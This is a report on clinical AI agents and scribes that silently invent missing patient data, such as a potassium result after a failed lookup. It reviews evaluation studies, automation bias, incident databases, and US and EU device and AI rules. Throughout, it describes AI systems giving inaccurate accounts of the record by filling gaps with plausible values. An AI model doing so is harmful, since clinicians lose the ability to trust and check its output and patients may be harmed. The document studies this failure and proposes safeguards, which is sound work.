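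Two further studies used human reviewers. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits at UCSF. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of model-written notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The two studies' rates look very different because each group counted different things.

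| Evaluation | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bodanki and colleagues, via Yesil Science | Single statements, judged by a detector | 11.79% flagged as hallucinations |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences, judged by clinicians | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Whole GPT-4 summaries | 42% with hallucinations |
| Kahl and colleagues | Physicians' comments on 147 summaries | 5 mentions |

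A low hallucination rate per sentence can still affect many notes. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucinated sentence (1 − 0.9853³⁰). This is close to the 42% reported by Kornblith and colleagues.

The errors also varied in severity. Kornblith and colleagues scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7 and found a mean of 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or above, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. In Asgari and colleagues' sample, 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management. Both studies used models that are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current products.

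### Evaluations closer to an agent's work

Stanford Health Care ran a ten-week pilot of a system that resembles a clinical agent more than a scribe. TechTarget describes it as an agentic workflow, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that drafted summaries of hospital stays every night and emailed them to 11 physicians for review. According to epocrates, omissions were the most frequent problem, at 25%, ahead of factual errors at 20% and invented content at only 2%.

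Some of the missing items were laboratory and pathology data that the hospital stores outside the clinical notes, so the system did not have them. A model might invent results in that situation, but omissions far outnumbered inventions, and the researchers judged the potential for harm to be low. However, the figures depend on which errors the reviewing physicians recognised, and an invented result is harder to recognise than an obvious omission. The pilot was also small, and its physicians knew they were testing a new tool.

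*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, describes an error very close to a filled gap. Clinicians rated summaries written by AI and by other clinicians. According to one AI summary, a doctor had decided to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". Doctors judge control by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, but the repeat test had not been done. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose well.

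The summary gave a reason that implied an HbA1c value without stating one, so a search for invented numbers would miss the error. The rater caught it by reading the full record. It was the only one of 11 errors in the AI summaries that a rater labelled as a hallucination. If reviewers apply the label that sparingly, a hospital that searches its feedback for "hallucination" may find only a fraction of the relevant cases.

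Overall quality scores for notes are an even weaker measure of gap-filling. In a 2026 comparison in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported by Healthcare Dive, human graders assessed primary care notes from 11 commercial AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The scribes scored lower in all ten areas of quality, with the largest deficits in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. This is good evidence against assuming that a polished AI note is as good as a clinician's, but it does not show how often the scribes invented facts. A thoroughness score could even reward gap-filling, because a note with every potassium result filled in looks more thorough than one that marks a test as missing.

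### Why reviewers miss plausible values

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct drafts, but they may check a fluent draft less carefully. This tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes is called automation bias. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial in which an AI tool in Epic's electronic health record drafted summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but the senior physicians who read the notes afterwards found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts.

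Fewer edits can also mean better writing, so edit counts alone would have made the tool look successful. Only a second reader caught the errors. Many hospitals have no second reader for routine notes, and some do not record whether the first reader checked anything. Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that Ontario's auditor general found that doctors did not have to confirm in the scribe system that they had verified a note.

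The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, told Healthcare Dive that clinicians may put less effort into review as they come to rely on a scribe. In the survey that accompanied the IP Insights evaluation, 45.9% of clinicians said they felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification.

Most errors that become public look strange or can be contradicted by the patient. Avant's collection includes a note that described an oral contraceptive prescription as being for a male patient, which almost any reader would question. The London man knew he was not diabetic, and the Australian patient knew she had never taken mushrooms, but neither would have known whether a potassium level in their record was invented. A published list of incidents is therefore a poor guide to what software usually invents, because ordinary, believable inventions are the least likely to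 appear on it.

Patients have fewer chances to help catch errors inside the chart. Duke University (2026) observes in a white paper that patients and families typically detect harm early, but that clinical AI tools are often invisible to them. It concludes that existing safety monitoring detects emerging AI risks poorly. Patients know that a scribe was used if the doctor asked for their consent, but they may have no sign that an agent searched their record before a ward round.

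### What incident databases contain

MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) is the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must file certain reports, and clinicians and patients can file others voluntarily. A report usually starts when somebody suspects that a device malfunctioned or contributed to an injury. Many chart summarisers and scribes are sold as software that falls outside the device rules, so reports about them have no obvious place in MAUDE. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reports are incomplete and it does not record how often each device was used without trouble.

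ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, runs a separate reporting network for healthcare providers, which it opened to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals can report a case there whatever its regulatory status. The change is only a few months old, so a small number of reports would be little evidence that AI errors are rare. Providers also have to know that AI was involved before they can report an AI error.

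In England, NHS staff record safety incidents in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK regulator, collects device reports separately through its Yellow Card scheme. The London case shows how an AI error could be reported without being identified as one. The official explanation was that an employee saved the wrong version. If the practice filed a report with that explanation, it would describe a clerical mistake, and a search for AI incidents would probably not find it.

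The problem affects more than one tool. Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients, found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records, where 27 scribes were in use (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Staff who correct a drug name before signing have little reason to file an incident report, because they see the correction as fixing a typing error.

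Databases built from news coverage have different limits. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), concerns clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, who said that Abridge's note-taking software often produced inaccurate notes. The entry combines an unknown number of notes with a dispute over regulation, and AI generated its description. It is useful for finding a complaint, but it represents a news story rather than a single incident.

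### Why a low count says little about frequency

An incident database records a filled gap as an AI error only if someone doubts the value, compares it with the source, works out that software generated it, files a report and chooses a category that mentions AI. Suppose people doubt 10% of these values, trace half of those to the software, report a fifth of the traced cases and code half of the reports as AI errors. Out of 1,000 filled gaps, the database would list five as AI errors. These percentages are assumptions for illustration, and no study has measured them for clinical agents.

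The first step is probably weakest when the number is believable. In the potassium case, the patient might develop a dangerous heart rhythm that evening, and a new blood test would show low potassium. Because the note says the level was 4.1 that morning, the team would conclude that it had fallen during the day and might report a reaction to digoxin. Nobody would have reason to suspect the note unless they opened the laboratory system and saw the morning's 2.9.

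Even rare invented values add up when a tool is widely used. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) reports that Epic's ART, which drafts messages for clinicians, runs in more than 150 health systems and produces about a million drafts a month. If one draft in 10,000 contained an invented value, this product alone would produce about 100 such drafts a month. At the reporting rate assumed above, the database would receive about one entry every two months.

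## When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and no statutory exclusion applies. In December 2016, Congress added the exclusions that matter for clinical agents in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 360j(o)). Whether a product is a device determines whether FDA can ask its maker for evidence of how it behaves when a lookup fails.

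### The questions to ask about each function

Section 520(o) classifies software functions rather than whole products, and an agent usually has several. For example, an agent that fetches a potassium result, warns that it is low and drafts a prescription has three functions. A maker or a hospital can ask the same questions about each function.

1. Does the maker intend the function for a medical purpose? Billing, scheduling and general wellness functions are not devices.
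2. Does the function only store or display the patient's chart? If so, exclusion (C) may apply.
3. Does it only transfer or display laboratory or device results? If so, exclusion (D) may apply.
4. Does it support a health professional's decision and meet four criteria? If so, exclusion (E) applies, and the function is non-device clinical decision support (CDS).
5. If no exclusion applies, has FDA announced that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against functions of this kind?

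When a product combines device and non-device functions, FDA cannot regulate the non-device functions as devices, but section 520(o)(2) lets it assess how they affect the device functions. This matters for filled gaps, which usually arise during retrieval but cause harm later, for example in an order. Retrieval is the function most likely to fall outside device regulation, but if the order-drafting function is a device, FDA can still examine what the retrieval function passes to it after a timeout.

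### Storing and displaying the record

Exclusion (C) covers software intended to "transfer, store, convert formats, or display the equivalent of a paper medical chart" under three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have "created, stored, transferred, or reviewed" the records. The records must be part of certified health information technology. The maker must not intend the function to "interpret or analyze patient records" for diagnosis or treatment.

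An agent that turns a FHIR Bundle into "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" is arguably converting formats, provided the Bundle contains the 4.1. If it doesn't, the agent's text is not equivalent to anything in a paper chart. The condition about health professionals does little to exclude a value missing from the Bundle, because a doctor who reads and signs the draft has reviewed it.

FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?* turns exclusion (C) into a set of yes-or-no questions for software makers. It also relaxes the certification condition, since FDA does not currently intend to enforce device requirements against uncertified record software that meets the other two conditions. An add-on agent is therefore not actively regulated merely because it lacks certification.

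Exclusion (D) covers "displaying clinical laboratory test or other device data and results", along with transferring, storing and converting them. It does not apply if the maker intends the function to interpret or analyse the results. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law journal article, adds that some of the software Congress excluded was arguably never under FDA's authority, either because it did not fit the device definition or because of free-speech limits on regulating software.

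Both exclusions depend on what the maker intends the function to do. So a search tool that its maker built and sold to show laboratory results probably remains a display tool even when it shows an invented potassium value, which is not a laboratory result.

Neither exclusion requires the software to disclose missing data. FDA does not count software that only displays or prints information under (C) or (D) as decision support, so the decision-support criteria don't apply to it. A tool that writes only a false "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" can therefore face fewer federal requirements than one that adds "consider a repeat test", although the false value is equally dangerous in both.

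### The four criteria for decision support

FDA explains exclusion (E) in guidance revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance replaces a 2022 version and is not legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the reissued text in full. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the January updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA did not seek public comment first. FDA still accepts comments on any guidance at any time, according to its *Clinical Decision Support Software* page (2026).

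A function has to meet all four criteria to stay outside device regulation.

| Criterion | What the function must do | Example for a clinical agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring systems | Reading a filed potassium result passes |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | A potassium result in the EHR counts |
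| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatment options passes, but a specific directive fails |
| 4 | Enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations | The output should show which inputs were missing |

FDA uses potassium to illustrate the boundary between Criteria 1 and 2. Software in a laboratory instrument that converts an electrical response into a potassium level fails Criterion 1, but the potassium result in the EHR is medical information under Criterion 2.

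Repeated measurements can change whether software is a device. Software that interprets daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be non-device CDS, but it is a device if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings from the chart to detect deterioration, because FDA treats those readings as a pattern. An agent that can query the whole chart might do both, so a maker that relies on exclusion (E) has to limit which data the agent may analyse as well as what it may recommend.

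The first two criteria do little to screen out a value the software invents to fill a gap. Such a value involves no signal, and FDA defines patient information by type, as information used in a patient's care. FDA expects clinical studies and guidelines to be accurate and validated, but it does not require the same of each patient value. Criterion 3 covers the form of the recommendation, so a list of sensible options based on a false potassium level can still pass, leaving Criterion 4 as the only one that might screen it out.

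### Whether a hidden gap defeats independent review

Under Criterion 4, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one of FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the criterion partly because its output indicates whether expected information from the record was missing. Another example is a tool for chronic lung disease that flags days with missing step counts.

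When an agent silently fills gaps, a doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendation, because part of that basis does not exist and nothing on the screen shows this. FDA treats lesser omissions as grounds for device status. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because it does not adequately disclose which information it considered. A filled gap is more misleading than an undisclosed input, because the doctor sees an input that appears complete but is false.

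The main counterargument is that section 520(o)(1) classifies a function by what it is intended to do, and no maker intends its agent to invent a potassium level. If the maker designed the product to cite a source for each value and to mark missing ones, an invented value is a malfunction. If malfunctions alone could change a product's classification, almost any excluded software would become a device the first time it failed.

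The maker can also point out that the statute does not mention missing inputs. FDA recommends disclosing them but allows other ways to enable independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had already argued that FDA imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute.

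But intended use depends on more than what the maker says. FDA's regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to objective intent, which a product's design and the circumstances of its sale can help to show. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* likewise warns that a product's functionality can trigger FDA oversight, as can its labels and marketing claims.

The product's design therefore matters more than a single error. If the software passes every timeout to the model and the note has a place for "no result available", one invented value is a malfunction, and the agent probably remains non-device CDS. If the software instead discards the error message, or the template accepts only a number after "K", the product cannot show the doctor that the input is missing. Its maker will then struggle to argue that the product is intended to enable independent review.

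The guidance does not resolve the harder case of a maker that sells its product unchanged after its own tests show that the software often fills gaps. Knowing about a defect is different from intending it, but the knowledge weakens any claim that doctors can review the displayed inputs. The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one possible method behind a recommendation, but none of its examples involves a language-model agent.

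Under Criterion 4, makers have good reason to show which inputs are missing, because doing so helps keep the product outside device regulation, but they have less reason to measure how often that display is wrong.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Faruq and Deoras explained in an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that FDA no longer considers urgency under Criterion 3 but still does under Criterion 4. An agent that suggests changes to long-term medication at a clinic visit could meet Criterion 4, while the same agent advising on a patient in cardiac arrest would not.

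FDA bases this position on automation bias, which in its view increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because nothing prompted them. The doctor in the potassium case makes both errors, signing the digoxin prescription because of the false 4.1 and leaving the low potassium untreated because nothing in the note suggests a problem.

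FDA also considers how much of the work the software automates. This matters for an agent that searches the chart, writes the note and drafts the order, because the doctor has little left to do except sign.

Time pressure explains only part of the problem, though. In the NYU Langone trial, residents left errors in AI drafts for general medicine admissions, which are rarely as urgent as a stroke or cardiac arrest. Extra time helps doctors catch a gap the AI has filled only if they use it to open the laboratory results.

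### Single recommendations and tools for patients

A function that gives a specific treatment directive fails Criterion 3 and is a device. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, it is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This policy, called enforcement discretion, covers, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

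This exception covers software that fails Criterion 3, but not software that fails Criterion 4. Software can qualify if it predicts a patient's general risk of future heart problems, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. An agent whose design hides missing inputs would not qualify either.

The exception also suits narrow tools better than general agents. A tool for one condition may have one appropriate answer by design, but when an agent takes open-ended requests, there might be one reasonable option for one patient and four for the next. Its maker therefore can't easily show in advance that the exception applies.

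Exclusion (E) covers only recommendations to health professionals. FDA says that software supporting or providing recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition, although its other policies may exempt some low-risk tools from enforcement. Software that only lets patients store and organise their own records is not a device if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

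### Four products classified

The table applies these rules to four common kinds of product. The classifications assume that each product works as its maker designed it, and FDA could classify a particular product differently.

| Product | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart search tool that shows a result with its date and source | Not a device, under (C) or (D) | It also interprets the result |
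| Pre-visit summary for a clinician | Not a device, under (C) or (E) | It hides missing inputs or supports urgent decisions |
| Agent that drafts the digoxin order | Device if it selects the drug or dose | The doctor specifies both and the agent only fills in the form |
| Patient-facing record assistant | Not a device if it only stores and displays records | It interprets results or recommends care |

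The chart search tool is display software if it only shows the laboratory's result when a doctor asks for today's potassium, whether or not it uses a language model. If it adds that the level is safe for starting digoxin, it is analysing the result, and the maker has to rely on exclusion (E).

A pre-visit summary is harder to classify because it has to leave things out. Compiling recent results and medicines resembles displaying the chart, but deciding which notes matter for today's visit comes close to analysis. FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet Criterion 3, so many summaries could qualify as non-device CDS. A cautious maker should assume that exclusion (E) applies and follow Criterion 4, which would mean writing "no potassium result found" when the search finds none.

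The digoxin agent falls between two of FDA's examples. Software that flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be non-device clinical decision support. Software is a device if it uses symptoms, diagnoses and the blood level of digoxin to identify patients at high risk of toxicity and indicates an antidote, because it provides a specific output and supports an urgent decision.

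In the potassium case, the doctor has already chosen digoxin. If the doctor also sets the dose, an agent that enters it in the form is doing nearly clerical work. But if the agent works out the dose itself, it provides a specific treatment output and probably fails Criterion 3. Enforcement discretion is uncertain because more than one dose, or another drug, may be reasonable, so the maker should plan for the software to be regulated as a device.

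The low-potassium flag could have protected this patient if it had read the laboratory's 2.9 directly. If it was a step within the same agent and used the invented 4.1, it would have given no warning. In this example, FDA's classification is the same in either case.

Whether a patient-facing assistant like Copilot Health, described in the previous section, counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker claims it is for. A maker that intends the assistant only to show users their own records can argue that an invented heart scan is a failure of display software. But a function intended to tell users what a scan means for their treatment meets the device definition, even when the scan report is real.

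### Bringing excluded software back under regulation

Section 520(o)(3) allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA, to bring functions excluded under (C), (D) or (E) back under device regulation. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must find that using the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish a proposed order with the evidence for that finding, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

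The Secretary has to consider four factors:

- the likelihood and severity of harm "if the software function were to not perform as intended"
- how far the maker intends the function to support a professional's judgement
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information or recommendation
- who will use the function, and in what setting

The objection that no maker intends fabrication has little force under the first factor, because that factor concerns what happens when the software fails. The third factor also counts against silent gap-filling, although a maker could reply that doctors can always open the original results.

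The main obstacle would be a lack of evidence, since neither the benchmarks nor the incident databases show how often agents fill gaps. A direct measurement would support an order much better than news reports would, especially if it also estimated how often the invented values would change treatment.

FDA can also regulate software that meets the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class of device, even if an exclusion would otherwise apply. Most chart search and summary tools are unlikely to meet those criteria.

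### What follows from device status

FDA divides devices into three classes. Under the U.S. Code, a device belongs in Class I if general controls, such as registration and labelling rules, can reasonably assure its safety and effectiveness. Class II devices are also subject to special controls and usually need FDA clearance before sale. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

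Quality-system rules may be as valuable as premarket review for addressing filled gaps. A maker subject to design controls must set requirements for its product and test whether the product meets them. It could require the agent to report every failed lookup as failed, and test this by deliberately breaking the agent's tools, as Zhan and colleagues did. Makers must also investigate complaints and report certain deaths and serious injuries, as the U.S. Code defines them. Device status can also affect which state-law claims patients can bring.

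When software stays outside the device definition, FDA's device rules don't require its maker to:

- test what the agent writes after a timeout or an empty search
- measure or disclose how often it invents values
- tell hospitals when a model update changes that rate
- report an injury that an invented value caused

The same gap exists in practice for devices under FDA enforcement discretion. EHR certification is a separate, voluntary programme and does not replace FDA review of an agent. A hospital that wants test results, notice of updates or incident reports from the maker should therefore require them in the contract, whatever the product's classification.

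### FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

FDA has not yet issued guidance specifically for generative or agentic AI. In August 2026, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The agency says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposed policy change, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), formal guidance could still be several steps away.

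Makers also have few precedents to follow. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Hospitals already use chart summarisers and scribes built on language models, so a lot of this software operates without FDA review.

The paper proposes ranking the risk of generative AI functions on two scales, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first scale covers the activity, which ranges from giving non-directive information, to directing action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The second covers the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. A digoxin agent would rank higher on the first scale if it placed the order itself than if it waited for a signature. The second scale suits filled gaps better than the intended-use test does, because it is based on what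 could happen if the output is wrong.

FDA recognises that information can influence a decision without an explicit recommendation. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "recommend" and "should". By that reasoning, displaying "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" beside a drafted digoxin order can influence the decision to sign, because it removes a reason not to.

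According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry greater risks, because patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability. That concern is plausible for a potassium level, but less so for an invented scan or diagnosis.

The paper suggests tests for review before sale that are modelled on medical training and licensing. Makers would first run standard benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running the software on real cases without letting it affect care. After sale, they might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of output. Lenz points out that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade it has been reluctant to make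 in the past.

That trade would be risky for filled gaps unless the benchmarks included failed lookups and the monitoring compared each sampled note with the patient's record and the tool-call log. The paper includes separate questions about agentic systems, so commenters had a chance to propose such tests.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

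The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two scales but argues that "device" should not include functions outside the statutory definition. If FDA agrees, the new framework would not cover a chart search tool that only displays results, even if it sometimes makes them up. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority at the other end of the scale, over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

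A federal development programme may provide a precedent. PYMNTS's *Federal Healthcare Agencies Prepare for Agentic AI* describes a plan to develop two agents for people with cardiovascular disease and obtain FDA authorisation within about three years. The agents would use health records, wearable-device data and information from patients to help with tasks such as managing medication, and would refer problems to clinicians when readings crossed set thresholds. If an agent invented a missing potassium result and the value fell on the safe side of a threshold, it would not make the referral, so FDA's review will need to cover what the agents do when a result is missing.

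## Device and AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support whose basis a doctor can independently review. A tool that falls outside FDA's device rules can therefore be a regulated device in France or Germany. From August 2028, many such devices will also have to log their operation. Great Britain treats many documentation tools as non-devices, but separate safety standards still apply to them in England.

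### What counts as a device in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation determine the intended purpose. Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, points out that how people actually use the software does not affect the intended purpose, which lets makers choose the regulatory category that suits them.

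The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, explains how to apply the definition in MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025). The guidance dates from 2019, and the group revised it in June 2025. It is not binding. For software that stands on its own, three questions matter:

1. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, losslessly compress or perform a "simple search"?
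2. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
3. Does the maker intend it for a medical purpose?

Software is a device if the answer to all three questions is yes. The answer to the second is nearly always yes for a clinical agent, because it works on one patient's chart, so the dispute is about the first and third.

### Where retrieval ends and a medical purpose begins

A simple search retrieves records that match the search terms. A program that finds the laboratory result of 2.9 and copies it to the screen does only this. According to MDCG, a search that uses natural language processing does not count as simple if it contributes to a medical purpose.

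A language model that generates the digits does something different, even when the digits are right. Blatti argues that language models go well beyond storage and search because of how they generate text. By that reasoning, almost everything an agent writes passes the first question, whether or not it fills a gap.

The third question is harder to answer with a yes. Under the guidance, software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if the maker intends that activity to serve a medical purpose. An invented potassium result is new medical information, but no maker intends the software to create it. MDCG also says that the risk of harm, "including a possible malfunction", is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. A display tool that sometimes fills gaps is therefore still classed as a display tool in the EU, and probably in the US.

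The classification of tools that write summaries is disputed. Blatti contends that documentation tools should count as devices because they supply the knowledge that doctors use to make a diagnosis, but acknowledges that most earlier scholars disagreed. A maker can reply that MDCG lists record systems and speech-to-text systems as non-devices, and that its own product only saves time on paperwork. Blatti's argument is stronger for a pre-visit summary, which is meant to inform the doctor's decisions, than for a referral letter that records decisions already made. The revised guidance doesn't settle the point, and Sideri (2025), in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, calls its shortage of examples about AI software "an obvious omission".

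The rules are much clearer for decision support. If software combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend treatment, MDCG treats it as a device. Its examples include an EHR module that analyses results and history to recommend therapy or warn of drug interactions. Software that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be non-device CDS in the US, but it is very likely a device in the EU, even if it clearly shows the basis for the warning.

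Makers may divide a product into device and non-device modules, but Sideri explains that the conformity assessment now has to include non-medical modules that affect the safety or performance of the whole. If a retrieval module supplies the potassium value to a dosing module, the maker has to examine what the retrieval module passes on after a timeout. The MDR's safety requirements also oblige software makers to reduce the risks from a single fault.

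### Rule 11 and the risk class

The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Rule 11 sets the class of software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions.

| Class | What the decisions could cause |
|---|---|
| IIa | Anything less than the harms below |
| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery |
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration |

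Separate provisions in Rule 11 cover software that monitors the body, and all other software is Class I. Few clinical agents that qualify as devices would be Class I, because nearly all of them inform treatment decisions.

MDCG guidance bases the higher classes on the harm that could result if someone acts on incorrect information. The harm that a false filled-in value could cause therefore affects a device's class, although filling gaps doesn't in itself make a product a device. An agent that chooses a digoxin dose from an invented potassium level could contribute to a fatal heart rhythm, which is an argument for Class III. A manufacturer could argue for Class IIb, because the class also depends on how much the information contributes to the decision and how ill the patient is.

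Software in Class IIa or above needs certification by a notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess devices. The maker of ordinary Class I software declares conformity itself.

### When a device becomes a high-risk AI system

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, and requires third-party assessment. An AI agent that is itself a Class IIa, IIb or III device meets both conditions, so its classification under Rule 11 largely decides its status under the AI Act.

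An AI system can also be classed as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes triage of emergency patients. The high-risk duties do not apply to a chart summariser that is neither a device nor on that list. Blatti therefore considers it crucial whether a summariser counts as a device.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, the list of laws that apply together with the AI Act. For products in Section B, the sector's own rules apply and the AI Act mostly does not apply directly. Two other changes could reduce what makers have to do:

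- **Safety components.** An AI component now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Components that solely provide user assistance, automation or convenience do not count. An agent that is itself the device gains nothing from this, but the maker of a larger device could describe a built-in record search as user assistance.
- **Duplicate duties.** The European Commission may limit an AI Act requirement where another law, such as the MDR, already gives equivalent protection. Risk management is a plausible candidate. Automatic logging is less so, because the MDR has no comparable express rule.

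The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They delay the high-risk rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For medical devices, the delay is one year from the original date of 2 August 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain every duty discussed below. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the dates by type of system.

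Article 111(2) gives further relief to products already on the market. A high-risk system sold before the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have their own deadline. An agent launched in early 2028 could therefore operate for years without the logging required of an identical agent launched after that date. Makers often replace the underlying language model, so a hospital should ask whether the maker regards each replacement as a significant change.

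### Duties that bear on filled gaps

Five articles of the AI Act matter most for an agent that might invent a value. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the July changes marked in the Act's text.

| Article | Duty | Application to a filled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically records events throughout its lifetime | The log should help show that a lookup failed before the value appeared |
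| 14 | People can oversee the system, interpret its output and override it | A reviewer needs to see which values the agent did not retrieve |
| 15 | The system is appropriately accurate and resilient to errors and faults | A timeout should not produce a potassium result |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The agent maker holds part of the evidence |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent overseers, monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The hospital holds the rest |

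Article 15 comes closest to addressing this failure. It requires a system to be resilient to faults in itself and its surroundings, which Zhan and colleagues tested by breaking their agents' tools. The maker must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But average accuracy could be high even if the maker never tested the system with failed lookups, so a hospital should also ask for results under faults.

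Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to remain aware of automation bias. A maker that takes this seriously would have the software mark values that have no source, so that doctors don't have to suspect a value before they check it.

Article 12 requires the log to capture events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system after sale, but it does not mention tool calls. A failed search followed by a definite number seems to be such an event. However, a maker might record only that a search took place and omit what it returned, which an investigator would need in the potassium case.

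Each party must keep only the logs it controls, which weakens the retention duties in practice because a hospital may control very few when the maker hosts the agent. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it. Patients can bring injury claims years after treatment, which is a reason to keep logs longer, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, gives makers another.

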